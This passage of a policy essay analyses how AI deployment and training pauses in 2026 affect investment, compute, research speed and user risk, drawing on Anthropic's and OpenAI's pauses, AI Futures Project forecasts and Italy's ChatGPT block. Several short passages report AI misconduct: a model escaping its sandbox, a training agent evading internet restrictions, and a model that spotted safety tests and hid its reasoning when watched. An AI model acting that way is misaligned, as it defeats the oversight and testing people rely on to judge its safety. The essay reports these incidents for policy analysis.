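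- $300 billion builds an advanced chip factory from scratch, in four to five years.

Every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay. These delays limit the effect of a short deployment pause. If investors wait for sales figures before starting a project that takes two and a half years, a three-month pause lengthens the whole cycle by about a tenth. Any resulting shortage of compute appears years later, when the data centres not ordered during the pause would have opened.

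Epoch AI gives several reasons why the effect it predicts might be smaller. Better tests of a model's economic value may let investors estimate returns before anyone deploys it. Construction can also go faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical.

Recent contracts look less cautious than Epoch AI's stepwise picture. Anthropic has promised to spend about 11 times its run rate on infrastructure, and OpenAI 15 times, without waiting for the results of one step before committing to the next. Still, both companies' sales were growing rapidly when they signed. At the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Suppliers and investors seem to be extrapolating from products already on the market, so funding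 still depends on deployment, though less closely than in Epoch AI's picture.

People who doubt the link point out that progress in AI has only partly depended on deploying the strongest models. For decades, general advances in chipmaking and consumer spending on video games made computing cheaper. Less powerful AI products, such as machine translation and speech recognition, also brought in revenue. Google funded its research laboratory DeepMind for years as a long-term investment, and much of its return came from specialised tools like speech synthesis.

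This reply was stronger when AI companies bought only a small share of the world's advanced chips. OpenAI is now a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* explains that OpenAI's revenue helps support expectations of further spending on AI computing. But the reply still applies to a narrow deployment pause, because a company that withholds only its newest model can keep earning from its other models, as Anthropic did in the spring.

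Some laboratories have raised large sums with nothing to sell. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and which has raised billions of dollars. Its investors are paying for the reputation of its researchers and the chance of an enormous return later. Because it has no product, a ban on releasing models would not reduce its revenue.

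The example shows that early funding does not require deployment, but it is much weaker evidence about funding on the scale of the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that a few billion dollars pays for one ordinary data centre, while Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion. Investors in a company with no product can also see how much other AI companies earn. If a government stopped all AI companies from selling new models, investors would have weaker evidence of what AI can earn, and investing in a distant product would look riskier.

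The claim that deployment drives investment is probably right for the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier companies now need, but mostly wrong for the first few billion. It is also more convincing for a long, industry-wide pause than for a three-month pause by one developer. Either kind of pause would affect companies with other income, such as Google, less than companies that depend on selling AI.

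### Anthropic's shares after 30 November

On Monday 30 November 2026, when Amodei disclosed Anthropic's release pause and six-week training delay, the company's shares opened about 7 per cent higher, Nolan reports. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and were still rising later in the week.

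The earlier prices in the table come mainly from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), and the December closes from AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (price set for the flotation) |
| 19 November | High of $115.10 on the first day of trading; closed at $97.17 |
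| 25 November | Low of $73.85 |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 |
| 2 December | Closed at $111.78 |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04, the highest close so far |

There are good reasons to doubt that these prices show investors welcome safety pauses. One is that the training delay was already public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new frontier model. Investors who had read the risk section learned little about the delay from the essay except the new start date in January.

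The investment bank Baird also began covering the shares that Monday, recommending them with a target price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but they may have made the company's technology look more valuable.

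Amodei's essay also contained good commercial news for Anthropic, which was replacing outside software with its own where it could and doing so faster with Claude. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day (Mynavi News, 2026). At least some investors seem to have read an essay about slowing down as evidence of how much Claude could already do.

AI shares were recovering by then after falling for weeks. Investors had worried about high valuations, the cost of infrastructure and the sudden departure of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. On 30 November, chip shares rose and the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, gained 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AktienCheck attributed the jump in Anthropic's shares to this wider recovery and knew of no company announcement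 that could have caused it.

Economists often estimate the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's movement that day with the movement they would otherwise expect. They base that expectation on months of earlier trading, but 30 November was only Anthropic's seventh trading day. The shares had fallen by more than 10 per cent on their second day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). They had dropped 9 per cent on 24 November and gained 11 per cent on the Friday before the essay. If the six-week delay had postponed every future profit by six weeks, the formula above would give a fall of about 1 per cent, which is too small to detect among movements this large.

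There was no large, immediate sell-off that day, which is unsurprising because the delay did not affect anything investors expected to earn soon. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell through the winter. Tech Trenches argues that the company delayed only the release of some later models and a training run that outsiders could not see, and that everything that would bring in money that quarter arrived on schedule.

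The flotation is somewhat better evidence than the price on one Monday. Buyers could read a prospectus in which Anthropic disclosed the training delay and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue. Investors still ordered nearly seven times the shares available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, a Bloomberg report, and Anthropic set the price above the range it had first proposed. A delay of a month or two, with the reasons explained, did not prevent the largest flotation on record, but buyers might have reacted very differently to a delay of a year.

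### OpenAI's autumn funding round

OpenAI's case seems to show the opposite. In the two months after its September pauses, its run rate stayed flat, and it reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, which valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

The pauses came before the trouble but did not necessarily cause it. OpenAI's sales had surged after GPT-6 launched in September, and the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the later stagnation on GPT-6.2 without mentioning the pauses. The interruption to training might have made GPT-6.2 weaker, in which case a development pause hurt revenue after a short delay, but this is a guess. OpenAI's heavy losses and general nervousness about AI shares also gave investors reasons to offer less.

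The market's reaction to OpenAI's sales figures is more informative about the link between revenue and capital. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was almost 20 per cent, or roughly $12 billion, below the company's internal target. When this became known on the evening of 3 December, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 5 per cent in overnight trading. Anthropic's fell by about 3 per cent, even though the news concerned its main rival. The next day, worries about OpenAI's revenue contributed to falls of 5.2 per cent in South Korea's main share index and 2.7 per cent in Japan's.

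Investors treated one developer's disappointing sales as a sign that AI infrastructure might pay off more slowly than they had hoped. A deployment pause that caused a shortfall of the same size could have a similar effect, and make it harder for other developers and their suppliers to raise money too. Investors might worry less if they knew the shortfall came from a temporary safety measure, because customers would still want the product.

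OpenAI is looking for growth in advertising, which has reached a run rate of $3 billion, and in cybersecurity products. Cybersecurity is also the area where it has restricted Astra most. As more of a company's expected revenue comes from dangerous capabilities, holding them back becomes more expensive, even if ordinary customers notice no difference.

### Contracts that a training pause does not cancel

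A development pause of a few weeks saves very little money, because the company has already agreed to pay for the computers it uses for training. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, six weeks of computing from SpaceXAI alone costs $4.3 billion, whether or not Anthropic uses it to train a new model.

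The company can still use its machines during the pause. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and a developer can also use spare capacity to serve more customers with its existing models. In a short pause, investors lose mainly because the next product arrives later. If the pause binds every developer, investors may even gain for a while, because a model that no competitor can improve on stays attractive for longer and its owner can collect revenue without paying for a replacement so soon. That advantage disappears if one large competitor keeps training.

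A development pause of several years would be far worse for investors. When Anthropic went public, they valued it at more than 18 times its revenue run rate, which makes sense only if they expect it to grow a great deal. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business built around "closing the loop", or using AI to develop more capable AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Banning that research would remove the main reason for the valuation. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would have to spend all of it for 11 years to meet its existing commitments.

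A pause would hurt chipmakers and builders at different times, though signed contracts would protect them at first. New orders would probably fall soon after a long pause began, since few companies would commit money to data centres for models they might not be allowed to train. Projects already under way could continue, and the finished buildings could run existing models or stand idle until training resumed. But if developers could no longer pay, the contracts would offer less protection than they seem to.

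Many of the suppliers are also investors. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its flotation, with Nvidia buying $10 billion of them. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of the company. Some of the capital that pays for compute therefore comes from companies that sell it. A long development pause would reduce those companies' sales, the value of their stakes and probably their willingness to invest more at the same time. A deployment pause could have the same effect, but only after weak revenue had forced developers to order less.

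These ties also put pressure on the companies that decide whether to pause. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Another explanation is that Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait of all developers, whereas a voluntary pause slows only Anthropic.

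Shareholders cannot simply overrule him. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, a separate trust can elect most of the board, and the shares sold privately to the chip and cloud companies carry no votes. Investors can still put pressure on him when Anthropic needs more money. It has enough cash for a short pause of either kind, but if revenue falls short of what it has promised to pay its suppliers, it will have to sell more shares, which investors can refuse to buy.

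## How each kind of pause affects the speed of research

A developer's research speed depends mainly on its computing power, its researchers and how much its existing models help them. A deployment pause can free machines and staff for research. It can also slow research later, because the company earns less money to buy chips and collects less data on what customers ask for and where the model fails them. A development pause takes resources away from research directly. But in the pauses so far, companies have stopped only part of the work, and which part they stop affects research speed more than the length of the pause does.

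### How much compute a deployment pause can free

Serving compute is the computing power that answers users' requests. Research compute is what a developer uses for experiments, AI research agents and training. Anthropic's prospectus shows how one leading developer divides its spending between the two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and perhaps another 7 per cent to free access to Claude. The rest, at least 66 per cent, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, the share for paying customers was at most 44 per cent.

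The share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell because Anthropic's spending on research compute rose about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3 times. Customers have also consistently wanted more computing than Anthropic had available, which kept the share down. The percentages measure money and may not match how the chips were divided. Still, they suggest that a deployment pause would free a smaller share of computing for research than it would have a year earlier.

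Suppose a developer uses 40 per cent of its compute to serve users and 60 per cent for research. If it stopped serving users and gave that compute to its researchers, they would have about 1.67 times as much compute as before. Anthropic could probably make this switch quickly, because all its kinds of work share one pool of compute.

Progress would speed up by less than 1.67 times. The best available guide is a July 2026 estimate for the opposite case, a cut in compute, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In the median simulation, a tenfold cut in a developer's research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

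The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because software keeps improving. In this version of the model, a system becomes more capable as it receives more training, and the value of that training depends on two things: how much computing the developer spends on it and how efficiently the software uses that computing. A tenfold cut at first makes progress ten times slower. Researchers continue to find better algorithms, though less quickly than before, and each one makes the remaining chips more useful. Progress therefore recovers part of its speed. In simplified form, the relationship is:

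change in speed = (change in research compute)ᶜ

c = (a + b)/(1 + b)

Here a measures how strongly research effort depends on computing power for experiments, and b measures how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. If they become harder very quickly, c is close to 1 and a tenfold cut in computing power slows progress almost tenfold. If they don't become harder at all, c equals a. The median estimate, a slowdown of about sixfold, corresponds to a c of about 0.78, because 10 to the power of 0.78 is about 6.

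The same formula works for increases in compute, assuming research responds to them as it does to cuts. The table applies the formula to three cases. In the third, the developer withholds only its newest model, which would have used a quarter of the developer's serving compute.

| What the developer does | Rise in research compute | Rise in speed of progress (median) | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
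| Serves users with 40 per cent of its compute, then moves all of it to research | 1.67 times | 1.49 times | 1.32 to 1.59 times |
| Has Anthropic's split from early 2026, then stops all paid and free access | 1.51 times | 1.38 times | 1.25 to 1.45 times |
| Serves users with 40 per cent, withholds the newest model and moves a quarter of that compute | 1.17 times | 1.13 times | 1.09 to 1.15 times |

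The figure of roughly 1.5 times in the first row is best read as an upper bound, because it applies only if the company withdraws every product. In a typical deployment pause, the older models stay on sale. Customers who would have switched to the new model keep using an old one, so the pause frees only the extra compute that the new model would have needed. A company with unmet demand, like Anthropic, may well use even that compute to serve more customers with its existing models.

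Staff are no easier to move to research, because the people who would have launched the new model may have to build the safeguards needed to release it, as happened at Anthropic before it launched Fable 5. In the AI Futures Project's model, extra researchers would make little difference anyway, because research depends much more on computing power for experiments than on labour.

A short hold therefore has little effect on research speed in either direction. If the developer in the last row held back its model for three months and moved all the spare compute to research, it would gain about 12 days of progress. The three-month hold in the earlier funding example cost $1.7 billion, which is about 2.4 per cent of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the coming year. If the company cut its research compute by that percentage for a year, it would lose about a week of progress. The loss of usage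 data is harder to estimate. Employees and older products still generate some data, but the public would use a new model for a much wider range of tasks than employees do.

A long, industry-wide deployment pause could slow research much more, because it could reduce the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower compute growth would affect AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes about half the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would instead double every eight.

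That result depends on the disputed assumption that researchers need more and more compute to keep finding better algorithms. If AI systems could instead improve their own software at an accelerating rate on existing chips, a shortage of money would slow progress far less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* does not count longer holds before public release as slowing AI progress, because capabilities continue to grow inside the company. That seems right for holds of a few months, but over several years the loss of funding could slow progress too.

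### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first training pause of the year came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models, while OpenAI kept selling its existing models and preparing Astra for release.

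80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* calls pausing an expensive decision, because rivals can use every week of a pause to release something better and attract customers, investors and researchers. The article also reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks were enough to improve security but not to determine whether the model was safe.

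OpenAI stopped a wider range of work in September, after an agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access. The company ended that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It planned to resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Work with older and weaker models could continue, and so could sales.

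Anthropic's delay, by contrast, applies only to the pretraining of its next frontier model, which the company moved from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company may extend it if its safety work is not ready. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei, in a note to his essay, says the smaller-scale research still under way will recover part of the lost time but far from all of it.

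Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, to projects on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are following them. Anthropic is also assessing whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. If the staff stay in their new jobs and the assessments become routine, these changes could slow Anthropic's research for longer than the delay lasts.

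Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Associated Press also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers think much of the increase comes from AI's help. At that speed, a company makes about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in 12 weeks the year before, so the same delay now loses it more progress.

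Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can check this pause. Outsiders never saw the original start date in November, they won't see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a delay that only the company can measure is a poor basis for asking competitors to delay too.

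### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how many days of delay such measures would cause. Its model has two main inputs, computing power and the efficiency of AI software. Human researchers and AI systems both improve the software, and they need computing power to run experiments. As AI becomes more capable, it does more of the research, which speeds up further progress in AI. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median result.

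Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's estimates for Anthropic's delay and for waiting periods, Amodei's proposed waits before a new model may help to improve its successors. Lifland measures the effect of waiting periods on two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it.
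- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | SAR | About 2 months |
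| 60–90 day waiting period | TED-AI | About 3.5–5 months |

The first figure is surprisingly low. Delaying the big training run by 42 days sets research back by only two or three days, probably because researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and improve existing ones. When the run begins in January, it can use what they have learned. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the setback. One possible reason is that such models represent progress as smooth, whereas a company that needs a new base model cannot get the same result by improving the old one.

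Lifland's estimate is consistent with Amodei's claim that the delay is substantial. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, and a late start on one model can matter a lot in a close race. Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive, which depends on much more than when one training run starts.

All these figures are uncertain. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are medians of wide distributions. The estimates also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid some of the delay by making many small upgrades, each below the threshold.

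Some of the model's inputs are closer to informed opinion than measurement. The project polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments. It is also unsure how fast software is improving now, although a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is plausible. Lifland and his colleagues welcome the waiting period and only want it to be longer. This counts against any suspicion that they underrate smaller measures because they want AI research to pause as soon as possible.

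### Why a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days

A waiting period does not stop research, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose that researchers work twice as fast with the current model as they would without AI, and three times as fast with its successor. During a 14-day wait they do the equivalent of 28 days of unaided work, when they could have done 42. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing work in a little under five days. In general:

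delay from each wait = length of wait × (1 − old research speed/new research speed)

In the example, the wait is 14 × (1 − 2/3), or about 4.7 days. If six successive models each speed up research by the same factor, the waits add up to 28 days. This calculation is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's simulations are far more detailed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) reaches a higher total but still thinks it is far too low. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days if no progress happened during them. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors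 do, so he objects that Anthropic will adopt only the 14-day wait unilaterally.

The formula also implies that if a new model turns out to help researchers less than expected, and barely speeds up their work, waiting to use it will barely delay the developer. Fist, Khan and colleagues find real evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up the growth of capabilities (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank). A waiting period suits that uncertainty fairly well, since it slows developers most when AI is speeding them up most.

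Amodei would let a government agency extend the initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Developers already use AI for more modest tasks, such as writing code to filter training data, and he sees the waiting period as a principled way to distinguish such tasks from full recursive self-improvement.

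Enforcement would be difficult. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. The same experiment can serve both safety and commercial purposes. A better method for training a model to follow instructions, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful to customers. Outside evaluators could examine doubtful cases, but they would need detailed access to the company's research.

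### Limiting research compute

Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies may use for research. The cap would cover experiments, AI research agents and training runs, so a company could not avoid it by moving machines between them. The company could still serve its customers, and might serve more of them using the machines freed by the cap. A deployment pause would have almost the opposite effect on how the company uses its machines.

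If the July estimate is right, a tenfold cut in research compute would stretch a year of progress to about six years, with a range of 3.5 to 8 years. By the same formula, halving research compute would stretch it to nearly 21 months. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay reduces progress by about as much as three days of a tenfold cut.

That estimate compares a company whose compute falls tenfold and then stays level with one whose compute stays level throughout. Developers actually keep buying more chips, so a fixed cap would slow them even more compared with their present course. But the slowdown may be smaller if the cut comes before AI has automated much of the coding. In simulations of a cut two years before that point, the median slowdown falls to about fivefold.

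*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on each company's total research compute and, below the cap, a tax that rises with use. A separate limit on single training runs would make cheating harder. The cap is meant for risks that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse, and the tax for social harms that grow gradually and that people need time to adjust to. The essay also proposes a tax on deploying very capable systems, in case they cause mass unemployment. Job losses would depend on how widely companies use AI, which a limit on research affects only indirectly.

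Amodei prefers a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule leaves developers alone until a model looks dangerous, while a cap also slows harmless research. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on this kind of rule. It considers a version in which developers must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they fail.

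His main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and could officially approve dangerous models. The rule might also take effect too late if progress is harder to stop than people expect. It would not cover algorithms that a thief could steal and use elsewhere, even if the developer never built a dangerous model with them.

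A cap on research compute avoids the need to judge each model, but a regulator, which can count a company's chips, would also have to know what they are used for. A company like Anthropic uses the same machines for research, serving customers and internal work, and an employee's ordinary request to Claude may be part of a research project. Limiting all of a company's compute would be easier to check, but it would also reduce service to customers.

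Fist and colleagues would set rules in advance for when automated research becomes too risky. Past that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research into safety, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want any intervention to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, which a general cap on research compute would not do. They are also unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. A cap may also slow research less than expected because, according to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability takes many times more compute than the last. A company that gives up a large share of its compute may therefore fall behind by less than that share suggests.

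### Whether progress catches up afterwards

The usual objection to a development pause is that it creates an overhang of unused chips, data and ideas. If progress jumped when the pause ended, the world would reach dangerous capabilities nearly as soon as it would have without a pause, but with less time to adjust to each new step.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to unusually fast progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit.

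Both conditions seem to hold for Anthropic's pretraining delay. The company plans to start the whole run at once, with its computers still in place and several more weeks of research to draw on. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is correct, the company will recover all but two or three of the 42 days. Less of the lost time can be recovered after a waiting period, because no large stock of unused machines builds up while researchers work with an older model. A waiting-period rule also stays in force from one model to the next, so it has no single end date after which progress could jump.

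A long compute cap could create a larger overhang. Under a tenfold cut, researchers would keep improving their algorithms but would lack the machines to use them fully. If the government suddenly restored all the compute, progress would at first be ten times as fast as under the cap. Since the cap had made progress about six times slower than normal, it would now be 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast as usual for that level of capability. This burst would fade as companies used up the stored improvements. If they had doubled their chips in the meantime, the initial speed would be more than three times normal.

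A cap on compute could also give researchers a reason to pursue efficiency gains that are hard to find, which they have little reason to do when compute is plentiful. If some of the methods they found also worked on very large systems, AI could become more capable after the cap than it would have been without one, though many of the methods might not work at that scale.

Supporters of slower development have several replies, the simplest of which is to end the restriction gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends caps that rise over time, or taxes with adjustable rates, so that the government can slow companies more or less as it learns about the risks. If the restriction ends gradually, the first of AI Impacts' conditions is not met.

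Another reply is that a long pause would reduce the number of chips waiting to be used. Companies would order fewer while they were not allowed to use them for research, and large data centres take years to build. Some opponents of a pause expect a very strong effect. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) writes that a pause would probably destroy the momentum of investment and cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. After that, AI would advance mostly through the gradual improvement of chips. wolajacy regards this as a disaster because humanity might never build superintelligence, but an AI winter would also leave little hardware for a sudden jump. A pause cannot cause both a collapse in investment and a huge stock of new chips, so critics who warn of both need to say which they expect.

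Even if progress later catches up, a pause may be useful because it gives companies time to repair security flaws and governments time to pass laws. Opponents reply that the timing may be bad. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* warns that an early pause uses up time before anyone knows which safety work will matter most. If progress then speeds up, the pause may give researchers no extra time in the critical period, and possibly leave them with less. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He finds it more promising to adjust the speed of development to how well society can cope.

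Lifland would still stop AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. An early pause would give governments time to negotiate one and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. The risk of an overhang matters less to him than whether a pause leads to an agreement, because an agreement could prevent the sudden restart.

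A deployment pause can also end in a jump in the abilities available to the public. The developer has nothing to catch up on because its research continues, but its customers may receive several months of progress at once when the pause ends. When Claude Fable 5 was released, the public gained access to abilities that Anthropic's staff had been using for 15 weeks. A longer pause would make the jump larger.

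## What rivals and users do when one developer or country holds back

People who can't use a new model still have the work they wanted it for, and some will find help elsewhere. Rival developers can use the time to catch up. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on how people who aren't bound by it respond.

### Five responses to a missing model

Someone who cannot get a new model can wait for it, keep using an older one, switch to a rival's model, download an open-weight model or evade the restriction. Evasion is realistic mainly when a government blocks a model that is on sale elsewhere, because a user can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. If the developer itself holds the model back, an outsider would have to steal the weights or borrow a tester's account.

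The effect on risk depends on how many people choose each response and how dangerous that response is:

risk during the pause = N × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + s₄r₄ + s₅r₅)

N is the number of people who would have used the missing model. Each s is the share of them who choose one of the five responses, and each r is the average risk from a person who chooses that response. The pause reduces risk if the sum in brackets is smaller than the average risk from a user of the missing model.

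In an invented example, a country blocks one company's new model, which 1,000 people would have used for $20 a month each. Each user would have created 10 units of risk on average, or 10,000 in total. The older model creates 3 units per user. An open-weight model creates 8, because it is weaker than the blocked model but nobody monitors it. People who wait create no risk and pay nothing, people who download an open-weight model pay no developer, and the rest still pay $20 a month.

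| | Rival's model is no better than the older one | Rival's model is equally capable and equally safe | Rival's model is equally capable but has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 200 people | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the older model | 600 | 250 | 250 |
| Switch to the rival | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Download an open-weight model | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Evade the block | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk per user of the rival's model | 3 | 10 | 15 |
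| People still using AI | 800 | 950 | 950 |
| Blocked company's monthly revenue | $13,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| All developers' monthly revenue | $15,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Total risk | 3,000 | 7,450 | 9,950 |

The block reduces risk by 70 per cent if no rival has anything as good. If a less careful rival does, the blocked company loses 70 per cent of its revenue from these customers, but the risk hardly changes.

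These averages don't separate ordinary users from the few who want to do harm. Those few create most of the risk, and they will look harder for a substitute than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A block could therefore stop a lot of ordinary use and little misuse. But even a determined attacker cannot switch to a capability that nobody else offers, so the effect on misuse depends more on the quality of the best available substitute than on how many ordinary customers leave.

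### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the sudden block to study what programmers do without the chatbot.

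They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The users were in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The two researchers compared the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays a week earlier, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

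The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Overall, the block had no statistically significant effect on how likely Italian programmers were to produce something on a given day. But their daily chance of closing an "issue" (a reported fault or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 per cent.

Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better at first. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something during the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain then shrank. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily correct, or it may have distracted them, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

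An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a more dramatic main finding. It covered about 8,000 programmers and used a narrower measure, whether they published finished software. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing fell by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. But such releases are rare, and broader measures of output in the same paper did not change significantly. The 2024 version replaces it and no longer presents this as the main finding, so it would be wrong to say that the block halved Italian programmers' output.

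Both versions found that Italians looked for ways round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how many VPN searches Italy would have had without it. Searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's normalised scale on the first working day, and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, barely changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9 per cent through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block.

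Another study of the same block, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the block ended. It also explains how evasion makes the measured effect too small. If a quarter of the affected users carry on as before, a study that counts everyone in Italy as blocked will find only three-quarters of the true effect. Search data do not measure the share of users who evaded the block, and many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices.

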